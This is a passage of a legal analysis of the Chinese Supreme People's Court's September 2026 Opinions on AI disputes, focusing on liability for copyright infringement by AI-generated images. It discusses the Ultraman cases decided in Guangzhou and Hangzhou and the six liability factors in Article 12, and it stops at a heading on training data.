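# AI-generated content, copyright infringement and patents under the Chinese Supreme People's Court's September 2026 Opinions on AI disputes

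## What the Supreme People's Court issued and what force it has

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued the Opinions on Hearing Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence According to Law (Fa Fa [2026] No. 10, "the Opinions"), which contain 24 articles on how the country's judges should decide AI disputes. China has no general AI statute, and judges have been working from the Civil Code, the Copyright Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and other existing statutes. The Opinions give guidance on applying those statutes to technologies such as chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars. Tao Kaiyuan, a vice-president of the Court, called them the first document of adjudication rules on AI from any country's highest court, according to 刘 (2026), *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, in China Youth Daily.

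The Opinions have five parts, according to the official release, 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). Articles 1 and 2 set out aims and principles. Articles 3 to 11 deal with civil wrongs such as deepfakes, invasions of privacy and accidents involving self-driving cars. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property, Articles 17 to 20 cover evidence and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 cover the guidance of lower courts.

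Three roles recur throughout. The developer builds or trains a model. The provider offers an AI service to the public, using its own model or someone else's, so one company can be both developer and provider. The user operates the service and causes it to produce an output.

安 (2026), writing for the business news service Yicai in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, reproduces the rules on infringement, open-source software and patents almost word for word. 人民网's *说法”特别策划——为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026) quotes the opening of the article on data. The intellectual property articles are outlined below.

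| Article | Subject | Rule in brief |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Infringement | Courts divide liability for infringing AI output among developer, provider and user |
| 13 | Open-source software | Courts may relieve those who publish open-source code of liability, especially if the code is free and they disclosed its risks |
| 14 | Patents | Tests for which AI-related inventions qualify, how much the applicant must disclose, and which human being is the inventor |
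| 15 | Technology contracts | Performance of contracts for AI technology |
| 16 | Data | Courts protect data that developers obtained lawfully; datasets that qualify as works also get copyright |

On the day the Opinions were published, Zhou Jiahai, Si Yanli and others from the Court's research office published the official commentary, "Understanding and Application" of the Opinions. The commentary has no legal force of its own, but it records the drafters' reasons, including why they left some things out.

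### How the Court drafted the text, and what it left blank

The Court set up a drafting group in 2025. The fullest account of its work is *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), in the court system's newspaper, 人民法院报. The group reviewed the AI questions judges asked most often on Fa Da Wang, the courts' internal question-and-answer service, and the relevant decisions in the People's Court Case Library, a database of cases chosen to guide other courts. It also tracked foreign legislation and case law, and consulted local courts, industry, academics and government departments. During the drafting, Li Jian, the chief judge of the Court's intellectual property division, promoted a cautious, case-by-case approach, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes*.

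In April 2026 the Court published a wider plan for the judicial protection of intellectual property up to 2030, *人民法院知识产权司法保护实施方案（2026—2030 年）* (最高人民法院, 2026), dated 17 April and numbered Fa Fa [2026] No. 4. According to the National Law Review's summary, the plan covers adjudication rules on three AI subjects: the legal attributes of AI-generated content, the use of training corpora, and the allocation of responsibility among developers, operators and users. On 20 April, court officials announced that the Court was preparing an AI guideline. They also said that courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and transactions in 2025, 25.6 percent more than the year before (Cao, 2026, *China's supreme court drafts guidelines to tackle AI disputes*). These disputes are different from AI copyright cases, so the figure is a poor guide to how many of those there are.

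The draft then went to the Court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body on judicial work, which reviewed it article by article, approved it overall and asked for changes. The drafters added protection for the likeness of dead people to Article 4 and wrote a new Article 20 on crimes committed with AI. They also strengthened Article 17, which now requires judges to guide the parties in producing evidence and to call on technical investigators and other experts when the technology is in dispute. The final text took effect on the day it was published.

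The Opinions leave out two questions that fall squarely within the April plan. The first is whether copyright can protect AI output (copyrightability), and the second is whether a developer who trains a model on other people's works without permission infringes their copyright. The Court's release quotes a passage of the national five-year plan that calls for exploring rules on who owns AI output, so the drafters knew that people wanted an answer. Li Jian explained that opinions had diverged widely during drafting and that understanding of both questions still had to deepen, as 刘 reported.

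The drafters call this *liubai* ("leaving blank"), a term from Chinese painting. According to People's Court Daily (人民法院报), they told the adjudication committee that the Court would for now guide lower courts through reference cases and answers on Fa Da Wang, and would write a formal rule once experience had built up. The committee endorsed the plan. Article 22 supports it with an instruction to make full use of the Case Library.

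Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar and vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, defends the approach in 法治网's *规则转译*, arguing that a hasty rule would lock the law into a position that might soon prove mistaken. His argument is reasonable, given how quickly the technology changes, but the approach leaves litigants with uncertainty. Until the reference cases accumulate, two courts can give opposite answers to the same question without departing from the Opinions.

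### Why "opinions" rank below a judicial interpretation

The Opinions rank below a judicial interpretation, the Supreme People's Court document with the greatest legal force. Under the Court's own rules on interpretation work, a judicial interpretation has the force of law, is titled an interpretation, provisions, rules, reply or decision, and has a number beginning with the characters Fa Shi. The Opinions have neither the right title nor the right number. They belong to a class that the Supreme People's Court Monitor (2025), a blog that follows the Court's output, lists separately as the "judicial normative document". A member of the adjudication committee also called the Opinions a "normative document" during the review. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, calls them a "judicial policy document" and says they create no new law but guide courts in applying existing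 law.

The text's rank affects how a judge may use it in a judgment. Under the Court's 2009 provisions on citation, judges must cite statutes, legislative interpretations or judicial interpretations as the basis of a civil judgment, and may use other normative documents only to support their reasoning. In its 2018 guidance on writing reasons, the Court included its own normative documents that rank below judicial interpretations among the arguments judges may use.

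If a judge finds a provider liable for an infringing picture, the judgment must be based on the Copyright Law or the Civil Code, not on the Opinions alone. The judge can cite Article 12 of the Opinions to explain why those statutes make the provider liable on the facts, for instance because it took no steps to prevent the infringement.

Some commentators give the Opinions more legal force. Li Jingbing, a lawyer who taught civil and commercial law for more than a decade, describes them in 财新网's *AI治理：最高法院裁判规则先行* as adjudication rules that courts can apply directly. Courts probably will apply them that way, but Li's description overstates their formal legal status. Sun's is more accurate, that the Court has "translated" existing rules for a new setting and has not built a separate body of law.

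Lower courts still have good reasons to follow the Opinions. The Court wrote them to direct courts at every level, and it can retry cases that those courts have decided. *以人为本智能向善* (2026), published in the Court's newspaper 人民法院报, explains that the Opinions also provide for higher courts to take over cases from the courts below them when major interests are at stake, the case would establish a rule, or the law needs uniform application. A judge who departed from the Opinions would therefore need a different reading of the same statutes and would have to expect a higher court to examine it. Zhao credits the text with "significant practical authority", and companies would be wise to plan for courts to follow it.

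The reference cases meant to address questions the Opinions leave open have similar force. Under the Court's 2024 working rules for the Case Library, judges must search the library and take similar cases into account. They may use the reasoning in those cases but may not cite them as the basis of a judgment.

### Fault as the default rule

Article 3 governs every civil claim over harm done with AI, including copyright claims, unless a statute provides otherwise. Zhao sets out the three standards of liability in Chinese tort law. Under ordinary fault liability, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant was at fault. Where a statute presumes fault, the defendant has to prove that it was not at fault. Under no-fault liability, the defendant is liable regardless of fault, but this standard applies only where a statute expressly provides for it.

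In Article 3, the Court instructs judges to apply the ordinary fault standard unless a statute expressly imposes a stricter one. This rule comes from the first paragraph of Article 1165 of the Civil Code, which makes a person liable if they infringe another's civil rights through fault and cause damage. Article 3 therefore does not change the law, but it rules out an argument claimants might otherwise have made, that AI is dangerous or opaque enough to justify a stricter standard without legislation.

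The Court's stated aim was to keep heavy liability from discouraging innovation while the AI industry is young, according to 人民日报's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展* (2026), in the Communist Party's main newspaper. The drafting group also reasoned that AI has too many uses for a single standard to suit them all, and that the Civil Code requires courts to apply the standard the law sets for each use.

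Most of the practical content of Article 3 is in its list of what judges should weigh when they decide whether a party was at fault, and how seriously:

- the specific setting in which the AI was at work, and how autonomous it was;
- how transparent the technology and the information about it were;
- the potential risks and how far their effects could reach;
- what developers and providers did to prevent or reduce infringement, and what was technically possible;
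- how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

The fourth item ties the standard of care to the state of the art. A provider has a weak defense if it never installed a cheap, well-known filter that would have stopped the output, but its inaction looks much less like fault if no known technique would have worked. The standard will therefore rise as filters improve, without any amendment to the Opinions. Sun adds that riskier uses, such as medical and financial AI, raise the provider's duty of care but leave the fault standard in place.

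Under Article 2, judges should also distinguish general-purpose from specialised models, and open-source from closed ones, because the people behind them differ in how much they can control. The AI system itself is never the responsible party, and Li Jian said that in copyright cases responsibility should match a party's capacity to control and its duty of care.

Under fault liability, a copyright owner has to show what a developer or provider did wrong, even though the defendant holds the training records and filter settings. The Court addressed this difficulty through rules of evidence and kept the fault standard. Some committee members evidently worried about leniency, since the committee also took the position that companies "cannot take the profits without bearing responsibility".

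### The copyright concepts behind the disputes

Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea, not the idea itself. Anyone may draw a giant hero who fights monsters, but copying a particular hero's face, costume and markings requires the owner's permission. Article 10 of the Copyright Law lists the owner's exclusive rights, three of which matter in AI cases.

The right of reproduction covers making one or more copies of a work, including by digitising it. A developer training an AI system loads works, analyses them and stores them on servers, and the lawyers 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026) think a court is quite likely to treat this as reproduction. A picture the system generates may also be a copy. The Guangzhou Internet Court held a provider liable in such a case on 8 February 2024. *China*, a note by the law firm Linklaters, calls this the country's first judgment on copyright infringement by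 AI-generated content.

The right of adaptation covers changing a work to create a new one with original features. A picture that redraws a protected character in a new style with new elements, but keeps it recognisable, may be an adaptation rather than a reproduction.

The right of communication through information networks covers making a work available to the public so that people can access it at a time and place they choose. Posting a picture on a website is the standard example. In one case in the Beijing Internet Court's 2025 collection *涉人工智能典型案例*, the claimant sued partly under this right because the defendant had used the claimant's picture to illustrate an online article. An AI service that generates a new image for one user at a time fits the definition less clearly, since there is no image on a server for the public to access until somebody asks for it.

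To prove that a defendant copied a work, a claimant normally shows access and substantial similarity. Access means that the defendant knew the earlier work or had a reasonable opportunity to encounter it. Substantial similarity means that the later work takes protected expression from the earlier one, not only its ideas. Both are necessary because copyright forbids copying, so two illustrators who independently make the same drawing do not infringe each other's rights.

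Generative AI complicates the first half of the test because a model may have trained on a picture that the user has never seen. The Court has kept close to the traditional formula for users. According to Li Jian, a user infringes if they knew or should have known of the earlier work, generated something substantially similar to it, and have no defence such as fair use. For the developer, access depends on what the training data contains.

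The last distinction is between direct and contributory infringement. A direct infringer does the reserved act, such as copying, without permission. A contributory infringer is liable because, through its own fault, it helped somebody else to infringe. For internet platforms the Civil Code fills in the second category with two articles:

- Under Article 1195, a platform that receives a valid notice of infringement must promptly take necessary measures, such as deleting the material. This is the "safe harbour": a platform that complies is normally safe.
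- Under Article 1197, a platform that knew or should have known of a user's infringement and took no necessary measures is jointly and severally liable with that user, so the owner can recover the full sum from either. Lawyers call this the "red flag" rule, because it catches platforms that ignore the obvious even when nobody has sent a notice.

Both articles assume that a user uploads something and a platform stores it. As Sun points out, a generative service works differently. The infringing picture does not exist until the model produces it, so the owner has no link to report and the provider has no file to delete. The Court addressed this problem in Article 7, which tells providers to stop generating the content and to block the prompts that produce it. But Article 7 covers reputation, privacy and other personality rights, not copyright. The Court wrote no separate article on the red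 flag rule, although the adjudication committee made clear that judges may apply Article 1197 to AI companies in suitable cases.

The drafters likened generative AI to platforms because they saw a close resemblance between it and earlier forms of online infringement. Xiong Qi, a law professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, had reached a similar result with more reservations in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任* (熊, 2025). He traces the difficulty to Chinese AI regulation, which never clearly separated providing content from providing a service. A content provider may be liable for direct infringement, while a company whose service others misuse is liable, at most, for its own fault in helping them. Xiong concedes that generative AI differs from a storage platform in the source of its content, how that content arises and how people use it, yet he would still treat its operator as a service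 provider. Where a particular prompt reliably reproduces a protected work, he would count changing the model's parameters among the necessary measures, which is a far heavier demand than deleting a file.

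## Ultraman in Guangzhou: who is liable when an AI service produces an infringing image

Ultraman is a silver giant from Japanese television who fights monsters. The Japanese company Tsuburaya Productions owns the copyright, and a Chinese company, SCLA, holds the exclusive licence for China. SCLA sued the operator of a website whose image generator drew Ultraman on request, and on 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator liable. Wu Nan (2025), a doctoral student at Nihon University, describes the judgment in detail in *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察*.

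### The judgment

The judgment calls the website "Tab", a pseudonym. Tab offered a chatbot and an image generator. By its own account, visitors could generate a certain number of pictures for free, and paying members could generate as many as they liked. The image generator used an outside developer's model through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The judgment does not name the developer.

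SCLA tested the service with three prompts, asking for Ultraman, Ultraman with long hair, and Ultraman in the style of an illustration. Each time, the site displayed pictures that the user could download. The court compared ten of them with the artwork for Ultraman Tiga, one version of the character.

Three of the ten pictures were close copies. They had the line from a crystal on the forehead down to the mouth, the egg-shaped eyes on either side of it, and the V-shaped breastplate of alternating stripes. The court held that these three infringed the right of reproduction. It held that the other seven infringed the right of adaptation because they preserved original expression from the design and added new features. Three of those looked like illustrations, and four merged Ultraman's typical features with somebody else's cartoon character. The court did not decide whether Tab had also infringed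 the right of communication through information networks, since the other two rights already covered the same conduct.

SCLA also had to show access. It produced registration certificates, awards and streaming records, and the court reasoned that Ultraman was famous in China and easy to watch on major video sites such as iQIYI. The court therefore presumed that Tab had had the opportunity to see the character unless Tab could prove otherwise. Wu Nan points out that Tab had not trained the model, so Tab's opportunity to watch Ultraman does not explain how the model could draw him. The developer's access would explain it, but the developer was not a party. This gap probably did not affect the result, because a model that draws the right breastplate when given only a name has almost certainly trained on pictures of it.

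Tab's main defence was that the pictures came from another company's model. The court rejected this under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, administrative rules in force since 15 August 2023. Article 22 defines a provider as anyone who uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, expressly including through an API. Tab therefore had a provider's responsibilities regardless of who built the model.

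In deciding damages, the court considered whether Tab was at fault. It inferred a duty of reasonable care from Article 4 of the Measures, which requires providers to respect intellectual property. Tab had breached this duty because it had no channel for complaints, did not warn users about potential risks, and did not label the pictures as AI-generated.

This is the weakest part of the judgment. A warning or a label would not have stopped the model from drawing Ultraman, and a complaints channel would have helped only after SCLA had found the problem. Xiong also argues that courts should not use the Measures as a direct basis for deciding copyright disputes, because they are public law and rest on statutes about network and data security.

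The court awarded SCLA 10,000 yuan, including its expenses, of the 300,000 yuan (about US$42,000) it had asked for. Neither SCLA's loss nor Tab's profit was proved, so the court estimated a figure from the fame of the character, the reach of the service, the cost of gathering evidence and Tab's conduct after SCLA sued. Tab had by then installed a keyword filter and stopped generating the pictures, and the court accepted that this had some effect. SCLA also had to pay 1,400 of the 2,900 yuan in court fees. For an owner in SCLA's position, the order to stop was the valuable part of the judgment. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, summarise it as an order to adopt technical measures that prevent users from generating infringing content.

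The court refused SCLA's other request, an order to delete the Ultraman material from the training data. According to Wu Nan, it refused because Tab had not trained the model. A Workers' Daily report, 时 (2026), *给AI训练“喂语料”，版权账怎么算？*, gives a slightly different reason, that SCLA had no direct evidence that Tab had used its works for training. On either account, the court did not hold that training on Ultraman pictures was lawful. Tab was the wrong defendant for that question, and it probably could not have deleted files from another company's dataset.

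### Article 12's six factors

Two and a half years later, the Supreme People's Court gave judges a longer list of factors. Under Article 12 of the Opinions, as People's Court Daily reports it, a court hearing a claim over infringing AI output weighs six factors to determine the liability of the developer, the provider and the user: the type of AI service, the characteristics of the industry, the source of the training data, how far each party participated, the necessary measures each took, and profit.

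Li Jian explained the list's purpose at the press conference, and Beijing Youth Daily's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) prints his answer in full. Nobody escapes liability just because an AI generated the content, and liability should match a party's control and its duty of care. Control concerns what the party was able to prevent, and the duty of care concerns what it ought to have prevented. Judges use the listed factors to assess both, then decide whether the party was at fault and how seriously.

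The type of service affects how easily a provider can foresee infringement. A company that offers to draw anything a customer describes should expect requests for famous characters, while the provider of a tool that cleans up scanned invoices has much less reason to. Tab ran a picture generator for the general public, so this factor counts against it.

Neither Li's answer nor the reports of Article 12 explain "the characteristics of the industry", but the Court's older rules on online copyright are a likely guide. According to Xiong, judges applying those rules ask what an average company in the industry could foresee and how well it could stop infringement. Tab would have difficulty under this test too. It installed a keyword filter between receiving the claim and the hearing, so a small company could evidently use the technique.

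Li asked who "fed" the training data to the model. In this case the outside developer chose the data, which helps Tab. This factor will matter more when users supply the training pictures themselves.

Participation means each person's part in producing the particular picture. SCLA's first prompt contributed only a name. The model added the stripes, the eyes and the crystal, and Tab provided the interface, passed on the request and delivered the result. The person who typed the prompt chose the subject, but the service produced the expression that copyright protects.

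Tab took no necessary measures before SCLA sued, but took an apparently effective one afterwards. SCLA said that Tab earned money when members topped up their accounts to buy more computing power. Tab replied that it had received no such payments, but according to 时, the court found that the service did profit from top-ups.

Five of the six factors point towards Tab's liability, so a court applying Article 12 would very probably reach the same result. It could give better reasons by basing fault on the lack of a filter that would have prevented the harm, instead of on the missing label. The developer's position would change more, because Article 12 lists developers beside providers and users, and in this case the data and most of the participation came from the developer. SCLA would now have good reason to sue the developer too.

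### Changing one fact at a time

If Tab had charged nothing and earned nothing, the profit factor would favour it, and a court would probably expect somewhat less care. According to 安, the official commentary says that people who give away open-source code owe a lower duty of care because they generally earn nothing from it and have little control over what others do with it. The point about earnings also fits a free picture generator, but the point about control does not, because the operator still sees every prompt and can block any of them. Free access would therefore be a reason to reduce damages, but a poor reason to excuse an operator who had no filter at all. A court would also want to know whether the service earned money from advertising or drew customers to a paid product.

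Next, suppose that Tab had used its outside model under a licence in which the developer promised that it had obtained the training data lawfully. Tab did use an outside model, and the Guangzhou court gave that no weight as a defence. Under Article 12, the promise would show that Tab had taken some care in choosing its supplier, and it would shift more of the responsibility to the developer. But as soon as anyone tried the service, Tab would still know that it could draw Ultraman. Permission to train on a picture also does not necessarily include permission to produce copies of it for the public. The licence would probably be most useful to Tab after the case, when it tried to recover its losses from the developer.

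The opposite change would hurt Tab more. If Tab had trained the model itself, the training data factor would weigh against it, and the court's reason for refusing to order deletion would no longer apply.

A working prompt filter would make the greatest difference. If Tab had blocked "Ultraman" and its obvious variants from the start, SCLA's three prompts would have produced nothing. A determined user could still get round the filter by describing a silver giant with a striped breastplate and a crystal on its forehead. That user would supply much of the expression as well as the intention to copy, so responsibility would move from provider to user under both the measures and the participation factors. Tab might still have to block the new wording after learning of it, but it would have a good argument against paying damages, since Article 3 of the Opinions ties fault to what was technically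 possible and no keyword filter catches every description.

### When the user infringes

SCLA sued only Tab, so no user was a party to the Guangzhou case. A user sued now would be judged by Li Jian's test, which requires knowledge, substantial similarity and the absence of an exemption.

A person who types "Ultraman" knows of Ultraman, so knowledge is easy to prove. It is harder to prove when somebody asks for "a heroic silver giant" and receives a picture of Ultraman without recognising him, although ignorance of such a famous character would be hard to believe. Wu Nan worries about people who refine a prompt over many rounds and accidentally produce something close to an existing work. If courts infer access merely because the work was online, nearly every such user becomes an infringer, and people will hesitate to use the tools. Li's wording leaves room to protect these users, provided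 that judges ask what the particular user should have known rather than only what was available online.

Wu Nan proposes dividing responsibility according to the prompt. If the prompt names an existing work, the user is at risk of liability, but a provider who took reasonable care and can trace where the output came from should not be liable. If the prompt was arbitrary and the user had no access to the work, the user should not be liable either. Wu Nan is wrong, however, to suggest judging similarity by whether the prompt copied the earlier work's wording rather than by whether the pictures look alike. The Guangzhou court was right to compare the pictures, because copyright in a drawing protects how it looks. A user who avoids the character's name but gets an image with the same breastplate has still obtained a copy.

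The exemption matters most for private users. Article 24 of the Copyright Law allows people to use a published work for their own study, research or enjoyment. A fan who generates an Ultraman picture and keeps it at home may therefore have a defence, but loses it by printing the picture on T-shirts and selling them.

It is unclear whether Article 12 itself contains this test. People's Court Daily and 安 both include users among those whose liability the article's six factors determine, but neither gives a separate test for users. Li stated the test immediately after the rules on what owners and developers must prove, and 安 reports the developers' rule as part of the Opinions, so Li may have been paraphrasing the text or adding his own explanation. This makes little practical difference, since judges must base the judgment on the Copyright Law either way.

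Article 12 also covers anyone who uses AI to make infringing counterfeits, advertise falsely, or inflate traffic and sales with fake clicks and orders. They are liable if this infringes another's rights or amounts to unfair competition. Li's examples were traders who use generated text, videos and virtual people to fake traffic and favourable reviews, and advertisers who use face-swapping to make bogus popular-science videos. These cases are simpler than Tab's because the trader chose to deceive and used AI to do it, so a court can apply the ordinary law of unfair competition without first working out who contributed what to the picture.

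### Whether the notice rule protects providers from copyright claims

Article 7 makes an AI service provider liable for infringing personality rights if it receives a notice and fails to act promptly. The notice must contain prima facie evidence of the infringement and the sender's real identity. A second rule covers users who maliciously induce a model to generate infringing content, and makes them liable alongside a provider that ignores a notice.

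The better reading is that Article 7 does not itself extend to copyright, but copyright owners could argue otherwise from the wording of its second rule. The first rule expressly concerns personality rights, while the official text of the second refers only to "infringing content" that harms others and to Article 1195 of the Civil Code. Read alone, the second rule could cover a user who prompts a model to copy Ultraman. However, Article 7 is in the part of the Opinions on general civil wrongs, copyright has its own article in the next part, and 刘's report of the press conference describes both rules as dealing with personality rights.

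Copyright owners can still send a notice, and a provider who ignores it will find it very hard to deny fault under Article 12. Article 1195 covers civil rights generally, and courts have applied the same kind of rule to online copyright for years. The drafters' comparison with earlier online infringement, reported in People's Court Daily, also applies about as well to a copied drawing as to a defamatory sentence.

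It is unclear whether a provider is liable if it received no notice, or received one and complied. The safe harbour would normally protect it, but under Article 12 its response is one of six factors, and a court could still find that it should have installed a filter earlier. Tab filtered the prompts after SCLA sued, and the court reduced the damages but still held it liable. A website that only stored users' pictures, and had no reason to suspect that they infringed copyright, would probably have paid nothing.

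### Host or copier

Whether the safe harbour applies to copyright depends on whether a generative service resembles a host. Xiong argues that it does, for three reasons. The infringing picture was never on the provider's servers before the user asked for it. The provider does not decide what goes into each picture, and the same prompt can produce different results. And if the picture reaches the public, it is normally because the user posts it. Xiong therefore compares the service to a search engine, which responds to whatever people type and cannot review every query in advance.

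Xiong also notes that when file-sharing, online shopping and video sites appeared, American courts extended the existing rules for storage services to them instead of inventing a new category each time. The European Union imposed heavier duties on large content-sharing platforms in 2019, but did so within the same category. Xiong wants Chinese courts to show similar restraint, partly because small companies cannot afford the filtering and licensing that the largest platforms can.

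In Xiong's scheme, a provider should have known of an infringement if it steered users towards infringing prompts. Otherwise, most of its duties begin after an infringement. It should correct a model that reliably reproduces a work and, when it receives a valid notice, mark the disputed output as possibly infringing. It should also forward the notice to the user and let the user object, since some outputs will be fair use and a provider cannot easily tell which.

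Wu Nan argues the opposite, that the provider itself is the direct infringer. The provider supplies the computation that produces the picture and earns money from it, and Tab's filter proved that the provider could control it. Wu Nan compares this with the Japanese "karaoke doctrine", which grew out of a 1988 decision of Japan's Supreme Court about a bar. Under that doctrine, a business that manages its customers' use of a work and profits from it counts as the user of the work. There is also a practical argument for holding the provider liable. The company that deals with the public is increasingly not the one that built the model, and if it can avoid liability because the generation happened elsewhere, much infringement will go unpunished or cost too much to pursue.

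Some of these arguments are too weak to show that the provider is a direct infringer. A video site also controls its service and profits from it, so control and profit alone don't distinguish a copier from a host. And a copyright owner can still recover damages if the provider is only a contributory infringer.

The better argument concerns who produced the expression. Some Chinese courts have compared the user to a photographer, who imagines the picture while the camera carries it out. In *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护*, an article about whether users can own copyright in AI pictures, Zhang Jinping (2025) points out that this comparison would also shift direct liability for infringement from the provider, which carries out the picture, to the user, who conceives it. He thinks the comparison is too weak to support that result, because a camera mechanically records what is in front of it, while generative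 AI converts an idea into expression with a kind of autonomy.

That fits the Guangzhou facts closely. Tab received only a name from the user and returned an image showing the character's costume in detail. A host receives the finished work from its user, so direct infringement describes what happened better than hosting does. Xiong's claim that providers can do little in advance is also less persuasive for well-known characters, since a list of blocked names is easy to set up. His hosting analogy is much stronger where users upload the pictures or train the models themselves, as in the later cases from Hangzhou and Shanghai.

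Wang Hua, a Beijing lawyer interviewed by 时, thinks a platform should get some safe-harbour protection if it uses a customer's upload only to answer that customer and neither stores it nor trains on it. He thinks a platform that trains on the upload is using the work for its own purposes and owes a higher duty of care.

The choice between the two theories matters in practice because a contributory infringer must have helped somebody else to infringe. In the Guangzhou case, SCLA entered the prompts to test its own licensed character, so it was hardly infringing, and an ordinary fan might have a private-use defence. An owner relying on the contributory theory might therefore have to find an infringing user before it could sue the provider, whereas the pictures are enough under the direct theory. Article 12 requires judges to assess fault and divide liability, but they can do that under either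 theory, so it does not settle which one applies.

### Six factors without weights

Liability under Article 12 is hard to predict because the Court did not rank the six factors. A free service with a poor filter and somebody else's training data could win before one judge and lose before another. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told 安 that the Opinions establish a layered system with different boundaries of responsibility for developers, providers and users. That description is generous to Article 12, which applies a single list to all three and leaves the judge to draw the boundaries.

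Experience with the Court's older rules on online copyright supports the objection. Those rules also rely on a list of factors, including the nature of the service, the likelihood of infringement and the platform's ability to manage information. Xiong reports that Chinese courts applying them have decided similar cases differently, especially on what platforms must do about algorithmic recommendation and filtering.

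Fixed weights, however, would be wrong just as often. The source of the training data had little bearing on Tab's fault, but it could decide a case in which a user had uploaded the pictures. The list also has some structure. If liability has to match control and the duty of care, profit cannot create liability for something a company could not prevent, and a company's neglect of an easy precaution should count heavily. Reference cases should add more detail over time.

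This is a good defence of having a list, but it does not help a company that has to design its service before those cases exist. Such a company can still improve the factors it controls. Zhao advises that its safeguards, technical records and responses to complaints may all affect a later finding of liability. For a picture generator, that means blocking the names of famous characters before launch, giving copyright owners an address for complaints, and adding new wordings to the filter as people find ways round it.

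## Ultraman in Hangzhou and Medusa in Shanghai: platforms whose users train the models

In the Guangzhou case, the person asking for Ultraman supplied little more than a name. In two later cases, users supplied pictures of a character and trained models to draw it, using tools and hosting provided by a platform. Courts in Hangzhou held the platform liable for helping its users infringe, while courts in Shanghai held the user liable and cleared the platform.

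### How a user makes a character model

A general image model can often draw a world-famous character from its name alone, but does badly with lesser-known ones, because few of its training pictures show them. Retraining the whole model would cost a hobbyist far too much. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap alternative. An image model consists mostly of large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and adds a correction to it, which is the product of two much narrower matrices, B and A:

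W′ = W + BA

A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns contains a million numbers. If B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, together they contain only 16,000 numbers, and training changes only those. The 8 is the "rank" in the method's name. The finished LoRA model is a small file that steers a large base model towards one character or style but cannot draw anything by itself.

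On the Hangzhou platform, as Ma and colleagues describe it, the process went like this:

1. A user chose to create a model and uploaded pictures of Ultraman.
2. The user picked a base model, adjusted the settings and ran the training, which produced an Ultraman LoRA model.
3. The user published the model with a cover picture and sample pictures, or shared it through a link.
4. Other users selected a base model, added the Ultraman LoRA model, typed a prompt and received a picture of Ultraman, which they could download, publish or share.

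Users made every choice about content, from picking the character and collecting the pictures to publishing the result. The platform supplied the software, storage and audience, and chose which models to recommend. The base model's developer contributed a general ability to draw and was not sued in either case.

### The Hangzhou judgment

SCLA, the Ultraman licensee from the Guangzhou case, sued in Hangzhou on 20 February 2024, twelve days after the Guangzhou judgment. The defendant was Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, according to the law firm CMS's case note, *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*. Its platform's name translates literally as "Tentacle AI", according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*. SCLA wanted Shuimu to stop the training and publishing of Ultraman models, delete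 all related models, pictures and data, block the character's name across the platform, and pay 300,000 yuan.

Shuimu replied that it offered a neutral tool with many lawful uses, that its users had uploaded all the Ultraman material, and that the base models were other people's open-source software. It also pointed to the intellectual property clauses in its user agreement and its procedure for removing content after a notice, and claimed the safe harbour.

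On 25 September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected the claim of direct infringement because there was no evidence that Shuimu itself had put the pictures or models online. But it held Shuimu liable for contributory infringement of the right of communication through information networks. Users had infringed that right by publishing them, and Shuimu should have known and had not taken the necessary measures.

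According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court reasoned that Ultraman is so well known that anyone could see the models were probably unauthorised, and that Shuimu had promoted them on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works". That promotion is the most damaging fact in the case, because a company that puts a model in a category for well-known characters would struggle to argue that it did not know whose character it was.

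The court also relied on the consistency of a LoRA model's output. An ordinary image model produces varied and rather unpredictable pictures, but one with the Ultraman add-on repeatedly drew Ultraman's distinctive features, so Shuimu could foresee infringement. This weakens one of Xiong's arguments for treating AI services as hosts, which is that a provider cannot predict what its model will draw.

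Shuimu's business model counted against it too. It adapted open-source models for particular uses, sold memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends. The court expected a business like that to understand how people were using its service.

As for measures, Shuimu stated in its user agreement that it would not review what users uploaded and published, and the evidence did not clearly show that it had a complaints channel in a prominent place. After SCLA sued, Shuimu blocked some of the content and began checking for intellectual property problems. The court took this as proof that Shuimu could have acted earlier.

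Shuimu had to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models and pay 30,000 yuan including costs, a tenth of the amount claimed. According to Ma and colleagues, the order also required it to take effective measures against further infringement.

SCLA appealed, mainly to establish unfair competition as well. It listed 18 pictures and models that resembled Ultraman less exactly, and argued that Shuimu was offering training targeted at the character. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024, saying that copyright law already dealt with the conduct and that the platform produced Ultraman content only when users supplied Ultraman material.

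The appeal judges also gave Shuimu credit for the steps it took after SCLA sued, which they saw as evidence that its business did not depend on infringement. They therefore treated the late filter as evidence of carelessness on the contributory infringement claim and of good faith on the unfair competition claim. The two findings are compatible because contributory infringement requires only that Shuimu should have known, while the unfair competition claim depended on whether it had acted dishonestly. A platform that receives a claim should still install a filter at once, since this can limit its liability even when it is too late to avoid liability altogether.

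### What the Hangzhou court said about training

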